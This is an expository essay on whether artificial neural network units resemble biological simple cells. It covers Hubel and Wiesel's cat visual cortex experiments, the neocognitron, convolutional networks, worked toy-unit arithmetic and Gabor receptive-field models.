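# Should Artificial Neurons Mirror Biological Feature Detectors? The Simple-Cell Analogy in Neural Network Interpretability

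## What does it mean for an artificial neuron to mirror a feature detector?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small arithmetic elements, called neurons or units, that are loosely modelled on nerve cells. A training procedure adjusts the connections between them until the network performs some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. "Unit" is the clearer term because "cell" can then refer only to biological neurons.

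The simple-cell analogy is the idea that artificial neurons do, or should, resemble simple cells, a well-studied type of biological neuron. In 1959 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) that fire when a line or edge at one angle falls on one place in the visual field. Physiologists later called these simple cells. They are the textbook example of a feature detector, a cell or artificial neuron whose activity people take as a sign that the input contains one describable thing.

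The analogy appeals to AI researchers because, if every unit in a network were a feature detector, they could understand the network by listing what each unit detects. They disagree about whether trained networks have such units, whether looking for them is a good way to study a network, and whether engineers should build networks that have them. Each question depends on different evidence, so a yes to one doesn't justify a yes to the others.

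### What a unit computes

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) uses an S-shaped "squashing" curve for this function. A common alternative is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

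Suppose an artificial neuron receives a 3×3 image patch in which bright pixels are 1 and dark pixels are 0. Its weights are 2 in the middle column and −1 in the outer columns, and its bias is −1. A bright vertical line down the middle produces 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. A horizontal line across the middle produces −1 + 2 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A vertical line one pixel to the left and a uniformly bright patch also produce 0. The weights form an excitatory strip between two inhibitory ones, as in a simple cell, and it is natural to call the unit a vertical-line detector.

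Calling the neuron a "line detector" is already an interpretation. A line at two-thirds brightness produces 3, and so does a fully bright line with one pixel missing, so the output doesn't distinguish a faint line from a broken one. Even a lone dot in the centre produces 1. The neuron's weights also don't show how the rest of the network uses its output.

A second unit with the same weights rotated 90 degrees would respond most strongly to horizontal lines. Together, the two units would form a small layer, a set of units that process the same input in parallel and pass their outputs to the next set.

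| Patch | Vertical unit | Horizontal unit | Vertical minus horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Horizontal line | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Cross | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Centre dot | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit's receptive field is the patch of image that can change its output, here nine pixels with their positive and negative weights. People also use the term for the input pattern that produces the unit's strongest response. Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to some inputs than to others. The vertical unit is highly selective between the two lines, but it responds equally to a uniform patch and a horizontal line.

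The two outputs can also serve as coordinates, which puts the vertical line at (5, 0) and the cross at (3, 3). These points lie in the layer's activation space. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) defines this space for a layer of any size, with one axis for each unit and one point for each image. A direction in the space is a weighted combination of units. The last column of the table is one such combination, and it tracks how much more vertical than horizontal the patch is, which neither unit tracks alone. A single unit is the special case of a direction that lies along one axis.

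Any direction can carry a meaning, and in a purely linear network the axes would not be special. As Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, one can rewrite the activity of such a network in any coordinates. Replacing the two outputs with their sum and difference, and adjusting the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. The ReLU removes that freedom because it acts on each unit separately. On what Black and colleagues call the "privileged basis" hypothesis, this encourages features to line up with single units but does not force them to. Researchers have found many polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features.

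### The argument from the visual cortex

Written out in full, the case for carrying the simple cell over to artificial networks has four steps:

1. The visual cortex has cells tuned to features that a person can describe.
2. This tuning fits the structure of natural scenes.
3. So it is a good way to represent the visual world.
4. So artificial units should be like that, or can be expected to be.

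Feature detectors such as simple cells do exist in the cortex, but they may not be typical. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) cites several studies in which clearly tuned cells, including simple cells, were relatively uncommon, while cells with ambiguous tuning often carried substantial information about the task. The argument seems to depend on something close to the claim that the cortex works by means of feature detectors, which is much stronger than the claim that it has them.

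The claim about natural scenes depends on redundancy, meaning that one part of an image is largely predictable from its neighbours. The physiologist Horace Barlow (2001) recalled that he and the psychologist Fred Attneave independently had the idea in the 1950s that a brain could not use all the information in its input unless much of that input were redundant. A cell tuned to a common pattern exploits this redundancy by representing many correlated pixels at once.

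The fit between tuning and scenes supports the claim that the code describes images economically. Whether the code is also a good way to represent the world depends on the task. An economical code can still be awkward for deciding whether the animal in a picture is a dog, so its usefulness for a particular task needs separate evidence.

Engineers can reach much of the same conclusion without relying on experiments on cats. LeCun argues that nearby pixels are highly correlated, so small neighbourhoods fall into a limited number of categories, such as edges and corners, and a network should therefore extract local features before combining them. If this is right, biology was a useful hint, but engineers don't have to defend the analogy to justify the design. But the argument is about local patterns in images and similar signals, such as speech, so it doesn't support the idea that a unit deep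 inside a network, or in one that processes text, will have a clear meaning.

The final step conflates an "ought" with a prediction, and the prediction has the better developed theory. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that two facts push brain cells towards single meanings: firing rates cannot go below zero, and firing uses energy. For example, let two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, each vary evenly between 0 and 1. If one cell fires at rate *a* and another at rate *b*, their average total rate is 1. If the cells instead carry the mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, the second mixture is sometimes negative, so it needs a constant 1/√2 added to it. The average total then rises to about 1.41, which is 41% more firing for the same information.

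This result is attractive partly because engineers can impose the same two conditions on artificial units. But separate coding has an advantage only if the joint distribution of the quantities is, roughly speaking, square enough, as it is in this example. Whittington and Dorrell also say that their argument relies mostly on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. They say that vision, the source of the simple-cell analogy, needs much more work because nobody knows the underlying algorithm there, or often even the task.

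### Three readings of the claim

"Artificial neurons mirror feature detectors" can be a description, a method or a design rule.

On the descriptive reading, trained networks contain units that each detect a nameable feature. Inspecting trained networks settles whether this is true, but Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, points out that a resemblance to the brain is informative only if nobody engineered it. Image networks have small receptive fields in early layers and larger ones later because their designers wired them that way, so this resemblance is not evidence for the descriptive reading. Better evidence is that training makes their first-layer weights look like Gabor functions, waves under a bell-shaped envelope that are the usual mathematical model of simple cells. Polysemantic units are evidence against the reading, as is the finding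 by Klindt and colleagues that some directions across several units are easier to interpret than the units themselves.

The methodological reading is that studying a network's units one at a time is a good way to understand the network. This could be false even for a network full of feature detectors, if the detectors had little effect on the output. The relevant evidence comes from interventions, mainly ablation, in which researchers silence a unit and measure how much performance drops. Barrett and colleagues review ablation experiments on image classifiers in which a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicted its importance for overall accuracy.

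On the prescriptive reading, engineers ought to design networks so that their units are feature detectors. Testing this claim requires building such networks and comparing them with ordinary ones on accuracy, robustness and how easily people can understand them. Findings about simple cells in cats are only indirect evidence, because they need a further argument that evolution and engineers face similar problems. The prescriptive reading does not depend on the descriptive one, and if ordinary training already produced clean feature detectors everywhere, engineers would not need to design for them.

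### From the neuron doctrine to the neocognitron

Physiologists borrowed some of their vocabulary from engineers before engineers borrowed anything from them. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that the frog's retina contains five classes of cell, each responsive to a different pattern in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) described these cells as performing "feature extraction", which pattern recognition researchers were coming to see as a necessary first step. He added that he and Keffer Hartline, who had both worked on the same cells, at first believed little of Lettvin's report.

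By 1972 Barlow had turned the idea into a programme, in a paper subtitled "A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?". The paper proposed five "dogmas", reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. First, understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, not at anything larger or smaller. Second, sensory systems are organized to represent the input as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible. Third, experience and development match each cell's trigger feature to redundant patterns in the input. Fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Fifth, a high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

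Much of the four-step argument is already here, along with a weakness. The arithmetic unit above produces a low number for a faint line that is certainly there, so even in this simple example the strength of a response doesn't measure certainty. The vision scientist David Marr had a more basic objection. He granted that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but argued that even a full description of the cells leaves out the computational theory, which explains what problem they solve and why.

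The doctrine also had a caricature, the "grandmother cell" that stands for one person or thing. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, the term began in a 1969 lecture at MIT, where Lettvin joked about a surgeon who removes the cells encoding a patient's mother. In Barlow's milder version, perception depends on a selection of cells rather than a single one.

Kunihiko Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) describes a simulated network close to the caricature. It alternates two kinds of unit, S-cells and C-cells, named after simple cells and complex cells. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but tolerates small shifts in the line's position. Each S-cell applies a grid of weights to a small patch of its input. S-cells are grouped into planes, and all the S-cells in a plane apply the same weights at different positions. A C-cell responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells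 in one plane responds, so a small shift of the pattern makes little difference. Further pairs of layers repeat this scheme on the output of the first.

Fukushima showed the network five digits, 0 to 4, twenty times each and without labels. After training, each digit activated exactly one C-cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other digit. The network learned ten digits only with carefully chosen settings. Fukushima acknowledged that the Hubel and Wiesel hierarchy did not hold in its original form, and he offered his network as a working hypothesis about the biology.

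The neocognitron's cells came to have single meanings largely through its learning rule. For each pattern, the procedure picked the most active S-cells as winners, with at most one per plane, then strengthened each winner's connections and copied the change to the rest of its plane. Fukushima noted that this rule kept two planes from detecting the same feature. The neocognitron therefore took both its layout and the idea that each element stands for something from neuroscience, and it used a separate mechanism to implement each.

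### What convolutional networks kept

The convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition, kept the neocognitron's layout but dropped its learning rule. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) noted their network's likeness to the neocognitron, but they trained it to read digits from US postal codes using backpropagation. This method works backwards from the error at the output and adjusts every weight to reduce it, without favoring units that have a single meaning.

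They chose the layout for engineering reasons. A detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, so units at different positions can share weights. With shared weights, the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, and having fewer parameters makes a network more likely to classify new digits correctly. The network misclassified 3.4% of the test set.

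*Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) later grouped all these designs as "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures". Banks of local filters (small grids of weights applied at every position) play the part of simple cells, and pooling, which averages or takes the maximum over neighbouring outputs, plays the part of complex cells. The family includes HMAX, a set of models from MIT that is a literal case of the prescriptive reading, because its designers fixed Gabor filters into the first stage by hand.

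In the same paper, a two-stage network with fully trained filters correctly classified 65.5% of images from Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. With random filters, and only the classifier on top trained, it still scored 62.9%. Removing the rectification and normalisation steps between filtering and pooling cut the random-filter score to 8.8%. This was one small dataset with 30 training images per category, so the result does not show that learned features are unimportant in general. But the Hubel-Wiesel layout evidently accounted for much of the accuracy there, since nobody had chosen or trained the random filters to detect anything. The success of convolutional networks is therefore good evidence for local filters and pooling, but much weaker evidence that each unit should have a meaning. Lindsay adds that after 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet far outperformed its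 rivals at recognising objects in photographs, computer-vision researchers kept varying the design to improve benchmark scores, and correspondence with biology was not a driving factor.

Researchers later returned to the idea of meaningful units as a way to study existing networks. Black and colleagues call individual units a "natural first place to start", given how well studying single neurons had served neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel had looked for the stimuli that made single neurons in a cat's visual cortex fire, and researchers began to do roughly the same with units in networks. In activation maximisation, for instance, a program synthesises an image that activates one chosen unit as strongly as possible, and a person looks at the image and names what it shows.

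Interpretability researchers adopted the physiologists' technique and, with it, their habit of treating what a neuron responds to as its function. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review of the neuroscience, quotes a definition of the receptive field as the feature of the world that activates a cell "and defines its function". This treats the cell's function as a matter of definition, when it ought to be an open question. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that pictures of single units encourage the assumptions that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task, and that the unit is representative of the network. Even the first and most modest assumption can fail. In their example, a unit responds to random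 static, but a program searching for its ideal input may return a plain grey square.

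## What did Hubel and Wiesel find in the cat's visual cortex?

Most of the cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded in the cat's V1 barely responded to general illumination, but fired strongly when a line or edge at one angle fell on the right part of the retina. This was surprising given what physiologists had found earlier in the visual pathway. Ganglion cells carry signals from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, which passes them on to V1. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler reported that the cat's ganglion cells have round receptive fields. In an "on-centre" cell, light on a small central disc raises the firing rate and light on the surrounding ring lowers it, while an "off-centre" cell does the reverse.

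Because centre and surround oppose each other, a spot of light that just fills the centre affects the cell more than light everywhere does. Hubel (1981) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, that when the sun goes behind a cloud, the light from black and white objects falls by the same large factor, and the cell's response to the scene hardly changes. The retina therefore already does more than pass on brightness. In 1958 Hubel joined Wiesel in Kuffler's laboratory, and they set out to map receptive fields in the same way further along the visual pathway.

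### The edge of a glass slide

The experiments required a motionless eye and a very stable electrode. Hubel and Wiesel used 24 cats for *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). They anaesthetised each animal, paralysed it with a muscle relaxant to stop its eyes moving, and kept it breathing artificially. They recorded the impulses of single cells from just outside them, using a sharpened tungsten wire that Hubel had developed in his previous job, and played the impulses through a loudspeaker.

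Hubel and Wiesel first projected spots onto the retina through a modified ophthalmoscope, an instrument for looking into the eye. To make a dark spot, they slid in a piece of glass with a black dot glued to it. For about a month, the cortical cells didn't respond. Then they recorded from one cell for nine hours. It did nothing for three or four hours, then gave some vague and inconsistent responses. As they were inserting the slide with the black dot, the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel put it. It was responding to the faint but sharp shadow of the glass's edge moving across the retina, not to the dot. The cell fired to this straight dark line only within a narrow range of orientations.

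Hubel and Wiesel spent months worrying that they had found an optical artefact. Hubel thought the best evidence against this was that several cells recorded in succession during one pass of the electrode responded best to different orientations. A flaw in the optics would presumably have given them all the same preferred orientation. The famous cell may not have been a simple cell. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016), a history of this research, classes it as a position-tolerant complex cell.

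### What makes a cell simple

In the 1959 series, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from several hundred cells and studied 45 thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. They mapped a receptive field by shining a small spot of light on one place after another, for about a second each, and noting whether the cell fired more or less. In one cell's receptive field, light suppressed firing within a vertical strip 1 degree of visual angle wide and 4 degrees long, and increased firing in areas on either side.

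The responses of a cell with the opposite arrangement, an excitatory strip between inhibitory flanks, show why small spots had been poor stimuli. A 1-degree spot in the centre produced a weak response, and an 8-degree spot covering the whole field produced none. A vertical slit of light, 1 degree by 8, produced a strong response. The same slit turned horizontal produced none, because although it still covered the central area that had responded to the small spot, it also covered larger parts of the inhibitory flanks, which cancelled the excitation.

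A region is called inhibitory because light on it suppresses the cell's firing. When the light goes off, the cell typically fires a burst, so dark bars can be effective stimuli too.

The definition of a simple cell comes from Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. This was a much larger study, with forty cats, 45 electrode penetrations and 303 cells, and they classified 233 of the cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell met four criteria:

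1. Its receptive field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions.
2. Light summed within a region, so a larger spot confined to that region had a larger effect.
3. The two kinds of region opposed each other, so lighting both at once produced little or no response.
4. The map of these regions was enough to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to other shapes, whether stationary or moving.

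These criteria don't include orientation. Ganglion cells and LGN cells also meet them, which is why Hubel and Wiesel chose the word "simple". The cortical cells differed in that their maps had straight, parallel boundaries instead of circular ones. The orientation of those boundaries determined the orientation of the best stimulus, and turning a slit more than 5 to 10 degrees away from it usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. No orientation seemed more common than the others.

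Hubel and Wiesel had well-established maps for only 116 of the 233 cells they classed as simple. They had studied the other 117 mainly with moving stimuli, were less certain of their maps, and warned that some might have turned out to be complex. Of the 116, 78 had a narrow central strip with flanks of the opposite kind, 21 had a wide centre with narrow flanks, and 17 had only two regions side by side, so that their best stationary stimulus was an edge between light and dark.

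### A simple cell on a 3×3 grid

If we remove the bias from the previous section's vertical-line unit, which has column weights of −1, +2 and −1, it becomes a reasonable toy model of a simple cell. Its response is the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative, since firing rates can't go below zero.

| Bright pixels | Weighted sum | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Middle column | 6 | 6 |
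| Top two pixels of the middle column | 4 | 4 |
| Any single row | 0 | 0 |
| All nine pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Left column | −3 | 0 |
| Left and middle columns | 3 | 3 |

The response rises from 4 to 6 as the bar grows longer, which shows summation. Uniform light gives zero because the −3 from each side cancels the +6 from the middle column. A horizontal bar also gives zero in any row. Hubel thought this balance was perhaps the most remarkable feature of the real cells. A line at right angles to the best one had no effect anywhere along the field, as though excitation and inhibition cancelled as precisely as acid and base in a titration.

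Moving the vertical bar one column to the left changes the sum from 6 to −3, but a firing rate can't be negative, so the cell is simply silent. It is also silent for a horizontal bar or uniform light, although only the displaced bar inhibits it. Hubel and Wiesel had this problem with real cells, many of which fired too slowly at rest for a drop to be visible. They therefore first raised the firing rate by lighting an excitatory region, then checked whether light elsewhere reduced it. In the grid, lighting the left column as well as the middle one cuts the response from 6 to 3, which reveals the inhibition.

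The last row of the table is also an edge, with light on the left and dark on the right. The model therefore responds to edges as well as lines, though half as strongly. It doesn't represent time, so it can't reproduce the burst of firing when a light goes off, or the responses to movement, which was generally a very powerful stimulus for the real cells.

### How the cortex might build one

LGN cells in the cat have round receptive fields like those in the retina, so Hubel and Wiesel reasoned that orientation selectivity must arise in the cortex. They proposed that a simple cell receives excitatory connections from many LGN cells whose receptive fields are centred along a straight line.

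Suppose each LGN cell has a weight of 8 on its central pixel and −1 on each of the eight pixels around it. A three-pixel bar through the centre produces 8 − 2 = 6, whether the bar is vertical or horizontal, so the cell alone has no preferred orientation. Now suppose three such cells sit one above another, a pixel apart, and we add their outputs. A vertical bar that runs through all three centres and one pixel beyond at each end produces 6 from each cell, for a total of 18. A three-pixel horizontal bar through the middle centre produces 6 from that cell and −3 from each of the other two, because it lies in their surrounds, so the total is 0. The column totals of the combined field are −9, 18 and −9, in the same proportions as in the 3×3 example.

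An LGN cell's contribution can be negative (−3) because the cell fires at rest. Light on its surround lowers that firing, so the cortical cell receives less excitation. The scheme can therefore produce inhibitory flanks without inhibitory connections, though Hubel and Wiesel thought the cortex might well use those too. They also suspected that off-centre LGN cells strengthen the flanks, because cortical cells respond less to diffuse light than the basic scheme would explain. They had no direct evidence for any of this and called the proposal tentative.

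Later experiments support the version of the model in which off-centre cells reinforce the inhibitory flanks, rather than the version with only a row of on-centre cells. According to Kayser and Miller, these experiments confirmed that the excitatory strips of simple cells receive input from on-centre LGN cells at the same place in the visual field, and the inhibitory strips from off-centre ones. *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex* also cites receptive-field mapping that found this match.

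The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the rest of the cortex adds. *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony in the Emergence of Cortical Feature* describes little if any dispute that direct LGN input establishes a cell's basic orientation preference, but models differ in how strong inhibition is. In *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, which is based on anatomical and physiological evidence, LGN connections make up only about 10% of the synaptic input to layer 4, the cortical layer where most of them end. Most of the input there comes from connections within the cortex, so they probably affect tuning.

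The assumption that LGN cells have perfectly round receptive fields is also questionable. According to *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells*, researchers have found mild orientation selectivity in the LGN of every species studied so far, and in the retina as well. If so, the cortex may partly sharpen a bias it receives instead of creating orientation selectivity itself. The aligned inputs are well supported, but they probably don't fully explain how sharply simple cells are tuned.

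### Complex and end-stopped cells

Complex cells failed the fourth criterion, since maps made with small spots didn't predict how the cells would respond. Often no map could be made, because spots had no effect or produced a mixture of "on" and "off" responses throughout the field. One such cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees wide. It fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right. It didn't respond when the whole region was lit. No fixed arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory areas can account for this, because the effect of light at a given point depended on where the edge was.

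Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives excitation from several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. We can model this by widening the grid to five columns and centring three copies of the simple cell on columns 2, 3 and 4. A vertical bar on column 3 gives sums of −3, 6 and −3. Since firing rates can't be negative, the complex cell receives 0 + 6 + 0 = 6, and it receives the same total if the bar moves to column 2 or 4. Adding the raw sums instead would give 0 for a bar on column 3 and 3 for a bar on column 2 or 4. The complex cell's tolerance to position therefore depends on negative sums being set to zero before the simple cells' outputs are added.

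Hubel and Wiesel noticed that the conditions for a strong response become steadily more specific from the retina to simple cells, but that a complex cell is less selective than the cells that supposedly feed it. It still requires a particular orientation but is less strict about position. They saw this as a possible step towards recognising a shape wherever it appears, and speculated that complex cells might converge on higher cells that respond to whole forms. Fukushima's neocognitron, which alternates S-cells and C-cells, more or less implements this idea as a program.

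Part of the evidence for the hierarchy was that simple cells were abundant in layer 4 and complex cells rare there, as expected if simple cells come first. But about half of complex cells respond much better to one direction of movement than to the opposite one, and Hubel thought this probably required inhibition with time delays, which the simple version of the hierarchy lacks. In monkeys, simple cells turned out to be relatively scarce, and the connections between layers didn't fit the hierarchy well either. He suggested that monkeys might skip the simple-cell step, with separate branches of a complex cell doing the equivalent work. By 1981 he was also calling the classification of receptive fields a jungle, partly because researchers used "simple" and "complex" differently and partly because the categories aren't cleanly separated.

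End-stopped cells led to a more definite revision. These cells respond best to a line of limited length, and respond less, or not at all, when the line is longer. Hubel estimated that perhaps 10 to 20% of V1 cells in cats and monkeys behave this way. He and Wiesel had named them "hypercomplex" because they thought these cells were the next stage after complex cells. Then another researcher, Dreher, found cells in the cat that were end-stopped but otherwise just like simple cells. Evidently both simple and complex cells can be end-stopped, so Hubel preferred the terms "simple end-stopped" and "complex end-stopped".

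### Orientation columns

Cells with the same preferred orientation are grouped together in the cortex. Whenever Hubel and Wiesel recorded two or three cells at once in their 1962 experiments, the cells had the same preferred orientation. They then compared electrode paths at different angles, making tiny burns along each path so they could find it later in brain slices. The preferred orientation stayed the same along the four paths that ran perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to the surface. Every oblique path crossed several orientations, and one strongly slanted path crossed nine.

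Hubel and Wiesel concluded that V1 contains columns, about half a millimetre wide at the surface, whose cells prefer the same orientation. Vernon Mountcastle had earlier found a similar vertical arrangement in the cortical area for touch. Later mapping showed that the cat's columns are mostly parallel slabs. The preferred orientation can also change very regularly across the cortex. In one slanted electrode penetration in a spider monkey, Hubel and Wiesel recorded 53 successive orientations without a large jump, with a shift of about 10 degrees every 50 micrometres.

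A single column contains both simple and complex cells, with overlapping fields in slightly different positions. These are the cells that must be connected under the wiring scheme, and Hubel called this realisation one of the most exciting moments of the work. Each column now seemed to process contours at one angle in one part of the visual field. That conclusion was inferred from how the cells are arranged, and some neuroscientists have since rejected it. Haueis quotes a 2005 review by Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, in which they describe "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

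### What the recordings left open

Hubel and Wiesel showed that some cells fire when an edge is present, but they did not test whether the cells exist in order to detect edges. They recorded how cells responded to patterns shown to an anaesthetised cat that wasn't using its vision for anything, and they neither silenced the cells nor tested what the cat could see without them. Hubel advised against calling the cells line detectors, because "they are no more line detectors than they are curve detectors". A short piece of a gentle curve is nearly straight, so a curve that crosses the receptive field at the right angle can drive the same cell.

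A single cell's firing rate is ambiguous, just as the artificial unit's output was. Hubel thought that if the perception of a line depends on these cells at all, it presumably depends on a set of them.

The stimuli also limited what Hubel and Wiesel could find. They had to search for each complex cell's best stimulus by trial and error, and in 1962 they acknowledged that they might over- or underestimate its complexity. Changes in method could alter their results substantially. In 1959 they found clear input from both eyes in only a fifth of cells. Three years later, after learning to stimulate matching points in the two eyes more precisely, they found it in 84%.

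The recordings also did not show that a later stage of the brain uses these cells' responses as information about edges. Hubel could predict quite well which V1 cells would respond when he looked at a white egg on a dark background. They would mainly be those whose fields crossed the egg's border where it ran at their preferred angle. How later stages assemble such responses into a perceived line or curve was "still a complete mystery" to him, and he added "if indeed anything like that happens at all". The higher cells in the 1962 paper that would respond to whole forms were hypothetical.

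Not all V1 cells fit the simple-cell picture. Hubel and Wiesel classified every cell in their 1962 sample as simple or complex, but they had warned in 1959 that their electrodes might miss small cells, or cells that are silent without a stimulus. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* cites later studies that found, in every layer of V1, receptive fields with no preferred orientation.

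In his Nobel lecture, Hubel recalled that he and Wiesel had ended a lecture a few years earlier by saying that V1 was probably now understood "in broad outline". But around 1979, Anita Hendrickson's group and Hubel's own laboratory independently stained monkey V1 for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase and saw a regular pattern of dark blobs, half a millimetre to a millimetre apart. Hubel and Margaret Livingstone then recorded from cells inside the blobs and found that these cells lacked orientation selectivity.

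Every primate that researchers had examined, including humans, had these blobs, but cats and other non-primates did not. The blobs are consistent with the findings in cats, but they show that generalising from those findings was risky. In more than twenty years of recording from V1, Hubel and Wiesel had missed a whole system of cells in the monkey, and in 1981 Hubel did not yet know its function.

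## Why do simple cells suit the edges and oscillations of natural scenes?

Hubel and Wiesel's recordings showed what simple cells respond to, but not why a visual system would have them. The usual explanation is that the cells suit natural scenes, which are full of edges and patches of repeating texture. To test this, researchers need a formula for the shape of a receptive field, a statistical description of natural images, and a definition of a good code for those images.

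### The Gabor function

The standard formula is the Gabor function. In the version that Mély and Serre give in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, the weight at a point (x, y) in the receptive field is

w = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ. These are the x and y axes turned through an angle θ, so that u runs across the field's stripes and v runs along them. The exponential is the bell-shaped envelope and the cosine is the wave under it. There are five parameters:

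- θ sets the orientation of the stripes.
- λ is the wavelength, the distance from one excitatory stripe to the next. Its inverse is the spatial frequency, usually in cycles per degree of visual angle.
- φ is the phase, which determines where the peaks of the wave fall relative to the centre of the envelope.
- σ is the width of the envelope across the stripes.
- γ is the aspect ratio. The envelope's length along the stripes is σ/γ, so a value below 1 makes the field longer than it is wide.

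Phase makes the difference between a bar detector and an edge detector. With a wavelength of 4 pixels and σ equal to 2, the weights along a row of seven pixels are:

| Pixel | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 |
| φ = π/2 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | 0.32 |

A bright line on pixel 0 produces 1 in the filter with φ = 0 and 0 in the filter with φ = π/2. Suppose instead that the image is an edge, with the three pixels on the left bright, the middle one half bright and the rest dark. The filter with φ = 0 then gives −0.11, so a cell with these weights would not fire, while the filter with φ = π/2 gives 0.56. Hubel and Wiesel had mapped simple cells of both types.

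The number of stripes depends on the ratio of envelope width to wavelength, σ/λ. A small ratio leaves room for only one excitatory and one inhibitory stripe, and a large ratio lets the wave go through several cycles before it fades. The table below shows this for filters with φ = π/2, simplified so that each stripe is one pixel wide. The last column compares the response to an edge with the response to a grating that lights up every excitatory stripe and no inhibitory one.

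| σ/λ | First stripe | Second stripe | Third stripe | Edge response as a share of grating response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 21% |

The stripes on one side of the centre have the opposite signs to those on the other. At a ratio of 0.25 the filter is an edge detector, and a grating produces hardly more response than an edge. At a ratio of 1 an edge is a poor stimulus, because its bright side covers excitatory and inhibitory stripes that mostly cancel. This filter is better described as detecting local oscillation, such as the ridges in corduroy or a clump of reeds.

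A filter can't measure both position and frequency precisely. To measure frequency precisely, it has to cover several cycles of a pattern, which makes it less precise about position. A Gabor filter's response across frequencies follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/(2πσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the filter's Gaussian envelope in space. If σ is half a degree, the standard deviation in frequency is 0.32 cycles per degree. Doubling σ halves this to 0.16, but makes the filter half as precise about position.

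The bell-shaped envelope gives the best trade-off because no other shape has a smaller product of the two spreads. (This strictly holds for a pair of Gabor functions a quarter of a cycle apart, treated as one complex function.) In 1980 this led to the suggestion that simple cells work like Gabor filters because such filters minimise the joint uncertainty, as van Hateren and van der Schaaf recount in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They point out that the argument is relatively independent of assumptions about images. On its own, it would make simple cells just as suitable in a world without edges.

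Gabor functions fit the receptive fields of real simple cells well. In 1987, Jones and Palmer fitted them to simple cells in the cat and found that the remaining error was statistically indistinguishable from noise. Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, measured the responses of 36 simple cells to drifting gratings of many frequencies and orientations. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, obtained good fits for 70 simple cells in macaque monkeys, after discarding 37 other measurements in which the eye might have moved.

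In at least half of Ringach's cells, σ/λ was below about 0.43, so a typical simple cell's receptive field has few stripes. Some fields were round blobs with hardly any orientation preference. The phases clustered around 0 and π/2, so bar-like and edge-like fields were more common than intermediate ones. Earlier studies of cats, however, had found all phases about equally often.

The Gabor function's good fit to simple cells doesn't show that the cortex minimises joint uncertainty, because other formulas fit too. Mély and Serre note that Gaussian derivatives, the successive slopes of a bell curve, also describe simple cells' receptive fields very well. The Gabor function is best treated as a convenient summary of the data.

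### What is special about natural images

Natural images are highly predictable. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes an experiment by Daniel Kersten in which people guessed the missing pixels in pictures with 16 grey levels. Each pixel could carry up to 4 bits of information, but the guesses were accurate enough to put the actual figure at about 1.4 bits.

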